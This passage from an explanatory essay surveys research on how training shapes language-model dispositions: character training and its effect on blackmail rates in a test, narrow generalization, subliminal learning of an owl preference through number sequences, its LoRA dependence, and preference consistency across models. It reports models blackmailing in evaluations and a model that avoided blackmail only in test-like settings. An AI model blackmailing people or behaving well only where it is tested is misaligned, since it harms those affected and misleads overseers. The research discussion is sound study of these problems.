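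They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, before the usual training in conversation. With a large set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of the stories narrated the character's thoughts as it handled criticism or set boundaries in difficult conversations. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

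After this training, however, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and when asked what they themselves believed. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model could similarly learn that Claude is supposed to be curious without fully adopting that trait.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, was less optimistic about such training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who also worked on the persona selection model, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

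Kutasov and colleagues had seen an example of this. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test, and it then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. Anyone judging by the blackmail test alone would have overestimated how much Sonnet 4.5's character had improved. Evidence that post-training has made a model honest or curious therefore needs to come from situations unlike those in training.

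### A preference passed on through numbers

Two models can learn from the same data and still end up with different preferences because they started with different weights. Cloud and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything other than numbers, they fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

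The preference for owls mostly failed to pass between models built on different base models, so the starting weights affected what the student learned from the numbers. If the numbers had contained a hidden message about owls, a different model might have been able to learn it too.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. In a simplified version, the student and the teacher start with identical weights, and then training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For any set of inputs, a matrix J describes how small changes in the weights change the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs therefore change by Jd. If the student takes one small step towards imitating those outputs, its weights change by

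s = α JᵀJd

where α is a small positive number. To see whether the student's weights have moved in the same direction as the teacher's, one multiplies the two changes together:

d · s = α ‖Jd‖²

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. While learning the numbers, it may also pick up the teacher's love of owls. A student that starts from different weights won't necessarily pick this up from the same numbers, because its weights work together in a different way.

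Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is much more fragile than this suggests, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a cheap way of fine-tuning. It leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here α controls the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated it can be. If W₀ is a 4,000 by 4,000 grid, it contains 16 million numbers, while A and B at rank 8 contain only 64,000 in total.

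Nief and colleagues trained students at many ranks, mainly using Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks and weakly or not at all at very low or very high ones. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, preferences no longer transferred.

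The preference also depended on Qwen's default instructions, which begin by giving its name and its maker. A student trained with those instructions on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the instructions, the same student did so in only 12.9%. Nief and colleagues then applied the learned correction only where the word "Qwen" appeared, and recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Applying it everywhere except at that word largely removed the effect.

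Their result is a good reason not to call such a preference a disposition, since changing one line of instructions can almost remove it. But it doesn't show that all subliminal learning depends on LoRA. OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably. Cloud and colleagues also found it without LoRA, in a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The student learned to recognize digits by imitating a teacher's outputs on images of random noise, although those outputs were unrelated to digits, provided both networks started with the same weights.

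These experiments isolate the influence of starting weights unusually well when they keep the data and architecture the same, as the one with digits does. Comparing two commercial models is less precise because their architectures and pretraining may also differ. A language model's weights at the start of fine-tuning also partly reflect its pretraining text.

### Similar preferences in different models

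Models from different companies often have similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave many models pairs of possible outcomes and asked which they preferred. From the answers, they estimated how much each model valued each outcome, using the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is the average value the model gives an outcome, σ is how much that value varies, and Φ turns the fraction into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time. If their difference equals the denominator, it should choose the one with the higher average about 84% of the time.

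The formula fitted the choices of more capable models better, which means their preferences were more consistent. More capable models also had preferences more like one another's. But these models learned from much of the same web text, went through similar post-training and mostly had closely related architectures. Any of these could have made their preferences alike, so the similarity doesn't show that intelligence leads different minds to the same values. Consistent answers about imaginary outcomes also don't show that a model would act to bring them about.

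A different approach is to give several models the same training and see whether it changes them equally. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) did something close to this in *Beneficial Trait RL*, based on earlier work at OpenAI. They used reinforcement learning to reward models for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. One open model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved in areas the training hadn't covered and became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. Two newer models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that these had less room for improvement and would have needed better training data. The models also differed in architecture, pretraining and earlier post-training, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

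To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to give differently built models the same pretraining and post-training, then compare their dispositions. Almost no experiments on language models do this. Architecture can affect behaviour, since a maze agent without memory can't learn to prefer corridors it hasn't visited. Language models are built very differently from brains, yet they can imitate many human dispositions after learning from human text. But neither fact shows how much a language model's architecture contributes to its dispositions.
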